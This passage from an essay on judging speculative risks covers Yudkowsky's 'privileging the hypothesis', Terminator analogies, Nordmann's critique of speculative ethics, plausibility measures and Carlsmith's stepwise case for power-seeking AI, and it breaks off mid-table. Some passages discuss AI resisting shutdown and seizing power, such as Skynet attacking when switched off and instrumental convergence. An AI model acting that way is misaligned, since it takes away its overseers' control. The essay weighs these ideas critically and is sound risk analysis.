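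Nonfiction can have this problem too. Anna's ten steps follow a single course of events, as do some published warnings about AI, such as the scenario *AI 2027*. But Anna can say which steps she doubts or describe another route, which a novelist could not do on every page and still tell a story.

Yudkowsky's other main complaint is that people let a famous film determine which question they ask. Journalists asked him whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, as if those two films covered the possibilities. *Terminator 2* gives the exact minute at which Skynet becomes self-aware, which makes it natural to ask when real machines will become self-aware. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told National Geographic that machine intelligence will keep developing unevenly instead of crossing a threshold into sentience. If he is right, the journalists would learn little even from a correct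 answer to their question.

American defence officials have reasoned from the same films. Reynolds (2023), in *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, quotes Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States would respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" that make decisions faster, even if the decisions are bad. The question is reasonable, but Reynolds worries that it leads people to overlook the less dramatic ways in which armies use AI, such as analysing intelligence and helping to select targets.

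The political scientist Daniel Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, argues that people treat films they know are invented as precedents because history offers few examples of a new technology threatening to end the world, and the examples that come to mind are often fictional. Yudkowsky compares this to remembering events on another planet. For example, someone who hears about a plan to build a very smart AI might ask, "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?"

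### How much evidence the question skips

Yudkowsky returned to the choice of question in *Privileging the Hypothesis* (2009), using an imagined murder in Largeville, a town of a million people. Someone has stabbed a man to death and left no fingerprints or witnesses. A detective suggests that the police consider Mortimer Snodgrass, because it could have been him. Two other detectives name their own enemies. Then a witness comes forward who saw a brown-haired person leaving the scene. Mortimer is the only one of the three suspects with brown hair, so the police conclude that he did it. If half the town has brown hair, the description also fits about 500,000 other people.

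Yudkowsky calls the detectives' mistake "privileging the hypothesis", which means singling out one possibility for attention without evidence that favours it over the rest. The mistake is harmful partly because imagining that Mortimer did it can make the police more confident that he did.

The evidence that the detectives skipped can be measured in bits, just as a claim's burden can. A bit of evidence is an observation that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so it doubles the odds. A million is about 2 to the 20th power, so the police need about 20 bits to single out one resident, and the witness gave them only one.

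In another of his examples, one box among a billion contains a diamond, and each reading from a detector supplies one bit of evidence. It takes about 27 bits to narrow the boxes down to ten. Each of those ten then has odds of 1 to 9, and four more bits in favour of one box multiply its odds by 16, which gives 16 to 9, or a probability of 64 percent. About 27 of the 31 bits are therefore used to narrow the billion boxes to ten.

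Yudkowsky says that people who begin by asking whether AIs will put everyone in capsules are jumping to a "100-bit proposition" without the 98 bits of evidence needed to make it worth considering. A claim with a burden of 100 bits starts with a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 1.3 × 10³⁰. Each bit of evidence doubles its odds, so after n bits they are approximately

2ⁿ / 2¹⁰⁰ = 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰⁰

For n = 98 this gives 2⁻², which is 1/4, or odds of 1 to 4.

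| Bits of evidence | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1.3 × 10³⁰ | almost 0 |
| 90 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.1 percent |
| 98 | 1 to 4 | 20 percent |
| 100 | 1 to 1 | 50 percent |
| 103 | 8 to 1 | 89 percent |
| 108 | 256 to 1 | 99.6 percent |

The claim needs 98 bits of evidence to reach a probability of 20 percent, and only ten more to reach near certainty. Anyone who opens the debate by asking "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has therefore assumed most of what they would have to prove.

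The figure of 100 is only an illustration, since Yudkowsky does not derive it. The claim that AI systems will escape human control in some way has a much smaller burden of proof than the claim that the future will contain capsules and a simulated world, so showing that *The Matrix* is absurdly improbable does nothing to refute the broader claim.

A claim can be worth discussing at odds lower than 1 to 4. At 90 bits the probability in the table is about one in a thousand, and a company with a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining a city's water would be foolish not to hold a meeting about it. A single piece of evidence can also supply many bits. A reliable informant who gives the police Mortimer's name supplies most of the 20 bits. Anna doesn't need 20 separate experiments to make her bacterium worth discussing, because ordinary knowledge that bacteria spread and mutate provides much of the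 evidence. But she does need something that points to water pipes in particular before she asks the company to spend time on them.

### "It sounds like science fiction"

Dismissing a danger because it resembles a film is also a mistake. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told Axios in *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) that the idea of AI ending humanity is "complete nonsense" and urged policymakers not to be guided by "science fiction." He also suggested that some companies talk about safety because they want regulations that favour them. Nvidia sells the chips that these companies use, so a listener could be equally suspicious of Huang's motives.

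Huang may mean that the people who warn of extinction offer only stories. That would be a fair objection, which they could answer with evidence. But a warning's resemblance to science fiction is no reason to doubt it. If writers choose plots for their drama, and would write about robot revolts whether or not they were going to happen, the existence of such plots is not evidence for or against the danger.

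The argument about AI is also older than *The Terminator* (1984), the film people usually have in mind. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes the mathematician Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control." In 1959 the statistician I. J. Good described how a machine could design a better machine, which could then design a better one. Stories about rebellious robots are older than both arguments, so fiction may have influenced Turing and Good, but that would not make their reasoning any better or worse.

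People who warn about AI also dismiss some scenarios as science fiction. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, wrote that robots resenting their low status were "the stuff of science fiction." It thought the more plausible danger was that AIs indifferent to people would take resources people need to survive. This usefully separates two hypotheses, but the resentful robots are implausible because there is no reason for a machine to develop a primate's feelings about status, not because they resemble fiction.

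A writer called skluug argued on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, that such attempts to keep a distance from Hollywood have gone too far, and that the honest answer to "Is this like *The Terminator*?" is yes. The film and the real concern share the claims that people may build AI more powerful than they are and that it may not share their goals. Skynet, the film's AI, doesn't hate humanity, although critics often cite such hatred as a difference between it and a real AI. It attacks because it sees people as a threat, and in *Terminator 2* it does so after its operators try to switch it off. Researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that AI systems with very different goals could all have a reason to stop people from interfering with them.

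skluug accepts that nobody expects time travel and that some researchers expect a catastrophe to unfold differently. The films also show a fairly even fight, which a much more intelligent machine would not allow, but that would make the real danger "worse than Terminator." As for the fear of sounding crazy, what people find crazy is the idea of machines exterminating humanity. A speaker who denies the resemblance and then describes machines exterminating humanity will only confuse them.

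In Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias defended comparisons to the film, as long as the speaker makes clear which part is relevant. The relevant danger is Skynet's decision to start a nuclear war, which happens off screen, not the android with the shotgun.

The comparison is a quick way to explain the concern to someone who knows the films, but it isn't evidence for it. skluug comes close to treating it as evidence when concluding that people write stories about AI turning on humanity because AI might really do that. People also write stories about time travel, so the existence of a story doesn't show that its events could happen. A better precedent in the same post is asteroid defence, which gained political support around the time two films about impacts came out in the 1990s. People had just seen a comet hit Jupiter, so the films drew attention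 to a danger for which there was already evidence.

### What a story can do

Fiction can suggest a hypothesis that nobody had thought to test. According to Centauri Dreams, a website about space exploration, science fiction authors ask what would happen if someone introduced a new idea; they don't make predictions. Its example is a small device for talking to people far away. Imagining the device encourages others to work out whether it is possible and how to build it.

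A story can also show that a set of assumptions is consistent. *The school of science fiction* quotes a definition by the novelist Philip K. Dick, who wanted one coherent idea to set the invented world apart from ours and produce a new society. Writing out the consequences of such an idea can reveal contradictions, and a writer who reaches the end without finding one has some reason, though a weak one, to think that the idea is possible. A good story can still hide a contradiction. Yglesias loves the first two *Terminator* films but calls their treatment of time travel inconsistent.

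H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) described aircraft dropping "atomic bombs" on cities three decades before the United States dropped them on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932 and conceived of the nuclear chain reaction the next year. But Wells's bombs go on exploding for days, and his war leads to a peaceful world government. A reader in 1914 could not have told from the novel that the bombs would come and the world government would not. The evidence for the bombs came partly from research on radioactivity that Wells had read about, but mostly from physics experiments that nobody had yet done.

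In *Terminator 2*, Skynet goes online on August 4, 1997, becomes self-aware on August 29 and launches its missiles at Russia. The date passed without a nuclear war, so the story was wrong as a forecast, but that leaves open whether an AI system could one day escape military control. Similarly, Hiroshima confirmed Wells's general idea about bombs but not his story.

Campaigners who want to show that strange predictions deserve respect usually choose examples whose outcome they already know. ControlAI's *Handling Common Reactions*, a guide to talking about the risks of AI, suggests answering "This sounds like science fiction" with the example of Simon Newcomb, an astronomer who declared in 1901 that no known machinery could carry people long distances through the air. The Wright brothers flew two years later. The example shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but not how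 often they are, because the guide leaves out the machines that experts called impossible and nobody ever built.

Suppose that 1,000 novels each describe a new invention and that 20 of the inventions later appear. A reader who picked one of the novels at random and believed it would have had only a 2 percent chance of being right, although a list of the 20 successes would look like foresight. The same list would be impressive if there had been only 25 novels. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to choose the novels without knowing whether their inventions appeared, decide in advance what counts as a match, and count the failures. Some of the 20 may not show foresight at all, because engineers sometimes build a device after reading about it.

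Fiction is better evidence of what people value than of what will happen. The novelist N. K. Jemisin told Big Think that science fiction, like other literature, examines whatever concerns its author in the present. Readers can also use it to express their own concerns. A student in Budapest who feared a future like the film *WALL-E*, in which machines do everything and people sit around, was saying that people need to feel useful, not predicting that future. That need matters to a decision about automation, however unlikely the film is.

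In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose experiments on such reactions. Researchers would simulate a future technology, assign participants to different versions of it, and measure what they think and do. Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge serious threats to the method's validity, presumably including that people may behave differently when the technology is real. Even a perfect experiment of this kind would not show whether anyone will invent the technology.

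### How stories move opinion

The defence analyst Paul Scharre, quoted by the Estonian research centre ICDS (2018), has wondered whether people would fear autonomous weapons if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested a version of this idea in an experiment published in 2018, which they describe in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which well-known science fiction films and series they had seen and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half answered the film questions first, so that they already had fictional robots in mind. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" increased opposition to them.

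Across the whole sample, neither the name nor the order of the questions had a significant effect. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had answered the questions about films first. When participants explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction and most gave moral or tactical reasons.

The experiment is good evidence that campaigners don't create opposition merely by saying "killer robots." It is weaker evidence about the effect of the films. Young and Carpenter could randomize the order of the questions but not how much science fiction people had watched over the years, and people who choose to watch a lot of it may differ from others in ways that also affect their views on weapons. Reading a list of titles is also a much milder reminder of science fiction than watching a two-hour film.

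*Beyond Robopocalypticism* (2013), a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, gives another reason to doubt that films explain the opposition to autonomous weapons. American science fiction also contains many friendly armed robots, but nobody seems to think of them when worrying about these weapons. If films simply taught people what to expect, the friendly robots should have made them less worried.

More recent research suggests that fiction affects what people can picture more than what they expect. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half before ChatGPT appeared and half afterwards. Fifty brought up science fiction unprompted. Only eight said it had not influenced them, and seven of those had referred to it anyway. The students described terrible futures easily, often just by naming a film, but struggled to describe good ones in detail.

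Few of them took the films literally. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic, two called it highly realistic, and most thought it exaggerated a real problem. These views are more careful than Yudkowsky's account might suggest, but they support his point about the choice of question, because someone who imagines a milder version of *The Terminator* has still started from the film. Vicsek and Pinter add that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they resemble a film, although their interviews did not measure how often this happens. The later group relied less on films, probably because they had used AI themselves. Because the study had only 60 students from one city and no random assignment, it can describe how people use fiction but cannot show how much fiction changes their opinions.

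Experiments with news articles give some idea of how large such changes might be. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026), 862 people in Germany read an article about a medical chatbot that stressed either its benefits or its risks. Those who read about the benefits trusted AI more. In a second experiment, 868 people read a different article and then talked to a chatbot, and the article affected their opinions only indirectly, by making them less afraid. The researchers call the effects modest. They chose a sample size that could detect influences that together explained only about 2 percent of the variation in people's answers.

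Some critics, including Reynolds in the case of war, fear that dramatic stories about AI will distract people from the harms it already causes. Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people in this way and found no such effect, according to a summary by Nathalie Huber of the University of Zurich. The warnings were presented as fact, so films could still have a different effect.

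The clearest experimental evidence that fiction itself changes opinions concerns politics. Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, ran three experiments with dystopian stories, which portray oppressive or ruined societies. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics or their belief that they could influence it. If stories about technology work the same way, a film could make Ben more willing to support a ban on the bacterium without changing his estimate of the danger. Asking him how likely the disaster is would then not reveal the film's influence.

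## Whether a scenario must be shown plausible before its consequences are discussed

People can stop asking how likely a disaster is even when no film has influenced them. Suppose Anna tells a town meeting that if the bacterium gets into the water pipes, thousands of people will have to leave their homes. Someone asks who would house them, someone else says the company should pay, and an hour later the meeting is arguing about the size of a compensation fund. Although nobody has said anything false, the meeting has heard no reason to expect the bacterium to get into the pipes.

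In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann complained that ethicists often debate what to do about a new technology before finding out whether it is coming. He was writing about nanotechnology, which manipulates matter on the scale of billionths of a metre, and human enhancement, the idea that technology could remove the limits of people's bodies and minds.

### How the "if" disappears

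Nordmann describes sentences that begin with a possible technology and end with a consequence that needs attention now. For example, if scientists can connect brains directly to machines, the machines may read people's thoughts, so the law must protect mental privacy. Or if molecular manufacturing, which would build objects molecule by molecule, arrives within 20 to 50 years, governments must prepare for an age of abundance. In each sentence, the speaker starts by supposing the technology and ends by treating it as inevitable, without having argued that it will arrive.

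A claim that a technology would be dangerous if it existed can be true and still give little reason for concern. If a mind-reading machine has a 1 percent chance of existing by some date, and would then have a 95 percent chance of threatening privacy, the chance of both is just under 1 percent. People who have debated only the threat to privacy may remember the 95 percent figure.

In Nordmann's clearest example, it is reasonable to say that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was as bad as murder. He objects when this is turned into the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder. The accusation is so serious that supporting the research seems obligatory, however remote its chance of success.

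He thinks people handled climate change better. They first satisfied themselves that the warming was real, or at least highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it, without asking ethicists to consider life in a world under water.

Nordmann has three objections to discussing a scenario's consequences before showing that it is plausible. One is that this rewards credulity. A scenario doesn't become more probable when other people propose wilder ones, yet he quotes a *Guardian* article that called a future of routine brain implants "anything but" far-fetched because it was the most conservative of several scenarios. He also warns against confusing what is physically possible with what people can build.

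Nordmann also objects that ethicists have limited time. While they debated mind-reading, doctors were already treating tremors and depression with deep brain stimulation, which uses implanted electrodes and can change a patient's mood. He thought the treatment deserved more of ethicists' time.

Finally, Nordmann argues that some of the questions make no sense, because people judge a change by values they have acquired in their present lives and so have no standpoint from which to say whether an altered humanity would be better. He wonders, for example, whether a crowd of people like Mahatma Gandhi or Martin Luther King would start beating each other up, even though having more such people might seem good. This may be a fair objection to plans for perfecting human nature, but it doesn't apply to most disasters, such as a city having no water, which people can judge to be bad by the values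 they already have.

### Who has to argue for the future

Nordmann also accuses the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord of reversing the burden of proof. In 2006 they suggested that much of the opposition to human enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. As a test, they proposed that someone who thinks it would be bad to make people more intelligent should consider whether it would also be bad to make them less intelligent. A person who rejects both changes seems to believe that human intelligence is already at the best possible level, and ought to explain why.

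Nordmann replies that people who want action on global warming have to produce evidence, whereas Bostrom and Ord demand a justification from those who refuse to prepare for an "unknown and unknowable future." He compares this demand to that of creationists who say that biologists must either prove evolution absolutely or accept creationism as just another unproven theory.

The comparison is unfair because Bostrom and Ord's test concerns whether enhancement would be good, not whether it will happen. Someone who thinks enhancement will never be possible can still be asked why any change in intelligence would be for the worse. Whately would have granted a presumption in favor of the current level of intelligence, and Bostrom and Ord offer a reason to withdraw it. Nordmann's complaint is justified only against someone who uses the test to suggest that enhancement is coming.

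Nordmann also criticizes a remark by Bostrom about AI. Bostrom wrote that assuming AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, is at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. He concluded that anyone who describes the year 2050 without human-level AI is "making a big assumption that could well turn out to be false," so it is important to consider that people may build intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann reads this as inferring from a lack of certainty that both possibilities are equally probable. He says Bostrom asks people to consider the consequences of something that "remains incredible."

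Bostrom rightly says that predicting a future without human-level AI is also a claim about the future, though he doesn't say that the two futures are equally likely. Someone who tells a town meeting that the pipes will be fine for 50 years needs reasons too. But uncertainty on both sides doesn't establish how probable human-level AI is. Bostrom needed evidence about AI to justify "could well," which is a stronger claim than "might conceivably."

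Patrick Lin and Fritz Allhoff reverse the burden more openly, in a passage that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson quotes in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* They point out that people once considered telephones, aeroplanes and personal computers impossible or impractical, and suggest treating most of nanotechnology's possibilities as reasonable "until proven otherwise." Like the campaigners who cite Simon Newcomb's mistake about flight, they count only the inventions that succeeded.

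### Reasons to talk before the evidence is in

In 2008, Rebecca Roache replied to the critics of speculation that some very unlikely events would be so bad that preparing for them is still the best choice. Hansson quotes Roache's example of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, whose "extremely slim chance" of destroying the Earth had led to a lawsuit. He answers that particles from space constantly hit the Earth with as much energy or more.

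Roache's example is poor, but the principle still holds, because a small chance of a huge loss can matter. It can't replace the plausibility check that Nordmann wants, though, because weighing a small probability against a large loss requires some idea of how small the probability is.

Just as a second liner needs less support than a ban, a discussion needs less than either. Suppose a meeting about Anna's story would cost the company $5,000, the disaster would cost $500 million, and a meeting would prevent one such disaster in ten. The meeting is worthwhile if the probability of the disaster is greater than

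5,000 / (0.1 × 500,000,000) = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. A ban that cost $50 million and was certain to prevent the disaster would need a probability of more than 1 in 10. Ben can therefore agree to the meeting while thinking that the ban would be absurd.

Hansson recalls that researchers paused some experiments with genetically modified organisms in 1974 and resumed them the next year, after participants at a conference agreed that the dangers were manageable. More than four decades later, he says, some activists and ethicists still describe the technology as largely unknown and potentially disastrous. If he is right, raising a possible danger can cause fear that lasts for years after scientists have addressed it.

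Waiting for proof also carries a risk. *Responsibility through Anticipation?* (Urueña, 2022) cites a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. Society can influence a technology most easily while it is new, but that is also when people know least about its effects. If Anna has to wait for proof that the bacterium will reach the pipes, the company may have put it in a thousand landfills by then.

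Nordmann himself accepts one kind of early discussion. Philosophers learn from Descartes' evil demon, who deceives people about everything they perceive, without believing it exists. Similarly, he says, people can learn what they value by asking whether they would choose to be immortal.

Armin Grunwald, a specialist in technology assessment, thinks speculation has a place as long as the people speculating are clear about what they know and don't know, but he classes it as explorative philosophy, not applied ethics. An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School similarly says that the more someone has to guess about a technology's features, the more they should keep to theory and avoid practical recommendations. By contrast, *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* defends speculation partly because it lets people raise questions that might otherwise go unasked.

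These views are compatible if people remember which kind of discussion they are having. People at the town meeting began by exploring what a loss of water would mean and ended by designing a compensation fund, without noticing that the discussion had changed.

### When opposite possibilities cancel

Ben could accept a meeting about Anna's story and still object that he can't hold one about every story. In an earlier article, Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, examined what he calls mere possibility arguments, which draw a conclusion from the bare fact that an action can have some result. They come in a negative and a positive form:

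- A can lead to B. B should not happen. So people should not do A.
- A can lead to B. B should happen. So people should do A.

Such an argument can be good enough to act on when caution has no downside, as when Larry treats a gun as loaded without checking. Hansson describes a similar case in which a visitor to an arms factory is about to fire a newly made pistol at his own head for fun.

Most decisions are harder because both choices have possible benefits. Hansson's example is research on tiny devices that carry drugs to the organ that needs them. The devices might have toxic effects that doctors discover only after many years, but they might also cure diseases better than existing treatments do, so the possibility of harm is not enough reason to stop the research.

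He proposes checking for an opposite effect that is no less plausible and at least as important. Let p be the probability of a harm, L the loss it would cause, q the probability of a benefit, and G its value. The expected effect of going ahead is

q × G − p × L

If nobody has a reason to think the possible harm is more likely than the possible benefit, and the benefit would be at least as large, the possible harm gives no overall reason to stop. Hansson adds that when the two effects are equally important, this defeats the argument against the technology but doesn't provide an argument for it.

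Ben might say that the bacterium could also remove plastic fragments from drinking water. That benefit would not offset the harm in Anna's story, because slightly cleaner water is worth much less than having water at all. Ben's reply would also fail if Anna had a laboratory report showing that the bacterium eats pipe material and he had no evidence that it cleans water. Opposite possibilities cancel out only when neither has better evidence or higher stakes.

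Applying the test can start a long argument. Hansson considers the fear that armies will attack with flying robots the size of insects. Armies could also use the robots to spy on each other, which might make war less likely. A critic could reply that terrorists might use them too, and a supporter could answer that the robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson doesn't try to settle the matter.

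His other test is whether the result is just as possible without the technology. Some critics of nanotechnology fear a "nano divide" between people who have it and people who don't. Hansson points out that almost any useful technology could create such a divide, including whatever researchers would develop instead. Similarly, if bacteria in landfills are just as likely to evolve the ability to eat pipes on their own, Anna's story is no reason to stop the company in particular.

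These tests guard against considering only the possibilities that someone has happened to mention, and against choosing the ones that suit the view one already holds. Many others could be considered, because almost any action could conceivably start a quarrel that ends in a war.

Evidence can justify dismissing a possibility without proving it impossible. In his later article, Hansson discusses the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Researchers compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people and found no difference in their rates of autism, and nobody has described a plausible way for the vaccine to cause it. The claim could still be true, but only in the sense that strawberry ice cream might cause autism or the vaccine might prevent it.

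### Checking more than whether it works

Dismissing some scenarios still leaves the question of how to examine the rest. In *Assessing Expectations*, Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011) agree with Nordmann that ethicists should not take promises on trust, but they think he focuses too narrowly on whether engineers can build the technology. A promise usually also implies that people will use the technology as intended and that the result will be good. They examine these three claims separately, as questions of feasibility, usability and desirability.

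Lucivero and colleagues' main example is a chip from the University of Twente that was meant to let men test their fertility at home. The chip counts sperm by measuring how each cell changes the electrical resistance between two electrodes. It could distinguish sperm from tiny balls, but the researchers had not yet shown that it could measure how well the sperm moved or whether they had the right shape. Lucivero and colleagues suggest visiting the laboratory, because scientists discuss such problems more openly there than in a press release.

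Even a chip that works could fail when used at home. The developers imagined that the user would see only that the test had worked and would then get the result from a gynaecologist. Patients and doctors can judge better than engineers whether men would repeat the test as often as necessary and wait for the result.

The promise also assumes that everyone wants the same thing. A patient might want to avoid the doctor altogether, while the doctor might feel responsible for checking the result. Values can also change along with technology. The contraceptive pill weakened the link between sex and reproduction, which Lucivero and colleagues think helped emancipate women and homosexuals. They conclude that claims about feasibility are often too bold, while claims about desirability are too conservative because they are based on today's morals.

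The same separation is useful for a warning. A biologist can judge whether the bacterium could live in cold groundwater, and someone who has run a landfill can judge whether staff would miss a leak for a month. How bad the result would be depends partly on whether the city has another source of water. Anna may have strong evidence on one of these points and none on another.

Lucivero and colleagues use "plausible" to mean that a particular audience finds a claim credible. This standard is risky because audiences find detailed stories credible for bad reasons. Their remedy is to compare the judgements of people with different knowledge, which can expose an assumption one group has missed but can't guarantee that a story every group finds convincing is true.

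Urueña also wants a wide range of people to scrutinise and negotiate how plausible and desirable an imagined future is. Nordmann had warned that talk about the future can make one outcome look fixed, distract people from the present and give them an illusion of control. Urueña agrees with much of this but argues that Nordmann defines anticipation too narrowly, because people can study a vision of the future to uncover its assumptions without trying to predict anything.

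Negotiation is a sensible way to decide how much risk a town should accept to its water, but it cannot establish whether the bacterium survives at five degrees.

### When "plausible" only means "not ruled out"

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives plausibility a mathematical meaning. He argues that a single probability of AI catastrophe, popularly called "p(doom)", hides how much the person giving it doesn't know.

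Lohn asks the reader to imagine a die with only three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. Only one of the six sides definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, which he calls Belief. Four sides could have a star, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone who assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would put the probability at 1/3.

Lohn divides an expert's opinion into certainty that an event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to 1. Then

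Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

Probability = C / (C + N)

| Case | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
| Expert with no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expert with great ignorance | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |
| Nobody knows anything | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | undefined |

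Both experts would say "25 percent," but one has a lot of evidence and the other has almost none. The last row follows from the same definitions. If nobody has any evidence for or against a claim, its Plausibility is 1, the highest possible value. Russell's teapot would also score 1 if people knew nothing about how teapots get anywhere.

This sense of plausibility is much weaker than the ordinary one, in which a plausible story has some reason in its favour. Lohn expects ignorance about AI to produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" that may encourage stronger policies. A policymaker who sees a Plausibility of 0.997 should also ask for the Belief, since a high Plausibility may mean only that nobody has investigated the question.

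Combining experts raises the same problem. Suppose two independent experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each opinion is ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.32, and the Plausibility is 1. If the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, their agreement on catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.2, or 0.03, and their agreement on safety is 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which leaves the Belief at 0.03. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives 0.03 / 0.71, or about 0.04.

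The combined Belief can therefore be about ten times higher or lower, depending on how strong the experts think the evidence is for and against the catastrophe. People rarely ask them this, and Lohn recommends doing so with two separate questions. He admits that the answers would still be attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that experts have had more practice with probabilities. But the answers would at least show whether a frightening number came from evidence or from the lack of it.

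### What happened to Nordmann's examples

Nordmann took one of his examples of credulity from the draft minutes of a workshop on brain-computer interfaces, which let paralysed people communicate through signals from their brains. According to the minutes, these devices had improved from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, in 2006, and at a similar rate of progress they might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020.

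Nordmann was right to distrust the calculation, because "a similar rate of progress" could mean two things, and neither gives the date recorded in the minutes. At eight bits a letter, 150 words a minute is roughly 7,000 bits a minute. If the speed kept multiplying by 20 every four years, it would have passed that level by 2014. If it instead kept gaining 38 bits a minute every four years, it would have reached only about 170 bits a minute by 2020, or around four words.

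The devices missed the date, but not by much. In 2023, a woman with ALS, a disease that paralyses the muscles, produced 62 words a minute by trying to speak, more than three times the previous record (Brown University, 2023). Scientific American's *New Brain Device Is First to Read Out Inner Speech* describes a newer implant that let people communicate at about 120 to 150 words a minute by thinking of what they wanted to say. That is a normal speed for conversation, though it doesn't measure accuracy. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* reports that in June 2026 researchers at the University of California, Davis, published a test of a speech implant in a patient's home.

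Nordmann also had a philosophical reason for doubt. Thoughts have meaning, and some theories hold that meaning exists only between people, not inside one person's brain. He argued that until philosophers settled such debates, engineers had not even started on the path to communicating thoughts at the speed of speech. But engineers didn't need to know what a thought is to place electrodes on the part of the brain that controls speech and learn to recognise the signals for words. These devices still can't read minds in general, but an implant that picks up silent words makes mental privacy a much more practical question than it was in 2007.

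He was further off about AI. By December 2026, AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. People still disagree about what counts as human-level, but human-level AI by 2050 is not incredible. Bostrom was right that a forecast that left it out might fail.

These outcomes count heavily against Nordmann's judgement of what was credible, but less against his rule that people should argue for the "if," because a claim can come true even if nobody had a good reason to believe it at the time. A fair test would also count the failures, as with predictions in novels. Nobody has stopped human ageing, and molecular manufacturing has not brought an age of abundance. If ethicists had discussed all of these scenarios in 2007, some of their work would have been useful and some wasted.

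Nordmann did offer a way to recognise reasonable extrapolations, which was to check whether someone is already funding research based on them. AI passes this test today because companies spend enormous sums trying to build systems that match or surpass people. AI would have had more difficulty passing it in 2007, when there was more time to prepare. But an early discussion might not have helped much, since nobody then knew what the systems would look like.

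### Whether papers on AI catastrophe argue for the "if"

*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) applies Nordmann's complaint to academic writing about AI and human extinction. The three researchers searched two large research databases in September 2024 and found 233 results. Removing duplicates and off-topic papers left 81, and at least two of them read each paper.

They found that many of the papers define AI by comparing it with humans, and often treat success in games or standard tests as a sign of general ability. A considerable share say that AI will escape control once it becomes conscious, self-aware or autonomous, usually without explaining how a machine would reach that state. Many calculate dates and probabilities. One, for instance, argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Almost none discuss the chips, electricity, money and politics that AI development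 depends on.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in a paper that it is an extraordinary claim that AI will keep improving at an accelerating rate until it exceeds people as much as people exceed mice, and that this claim needs extraordinary evidence. He points to physical limits on computer chips and to the falling productivity of research. AI has since improved quickly despite these obstacles, which weakens his case for a slowdown but doesn't prove that the improvement can continue that far.

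Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are mostly speculative worries rather than plausible developments that policymakers must prioritize. Their evidence doesn't support this conclusion. They have shown that many authors don't argue for the premise of their scenarios, which doesn't make the premise false. The danger also doesn't depend on consciousness. The argument in one of the papers they reviewed requires only that AI be better than people at some strategically important tasks, such as planning, persuasion and hacking.

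The researchers limited themselves to peer-reviewed articles because they expected these to be well argued, but they acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. They report most findings in words like "many" and "few," so readers can't tell how common each fault is.

Their advice to tie predictions to economic and material facts is still good. A claim that AI will surpass people by a certain year is easier to check if its author says how many chips and how much electricity that would take. They also suggest asking whether an author has a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI. The same question applies to people with an interest in dismissing the danger, and in both cases the answer affects how far to trust the speaker, not whether the claim is true. A survey of 81 papers can describe how a field usually argues, but the case for an AI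 catastrophe depends on its best arguments, so one sound paper would be enough even if the other 80 were careless.

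## Multiplying the steps for and against AI catastrophe

Some authors do argue for every step. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), a philosopher then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divided one route to an AI catastrophe into six claims about the years up to 2070. He gave reasons for each claim and estimated its probability assuming all the earlier claims were true. He focused on AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems would also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people.

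| Claim about the years up to 2070 | Probability if the earlier claims are true | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
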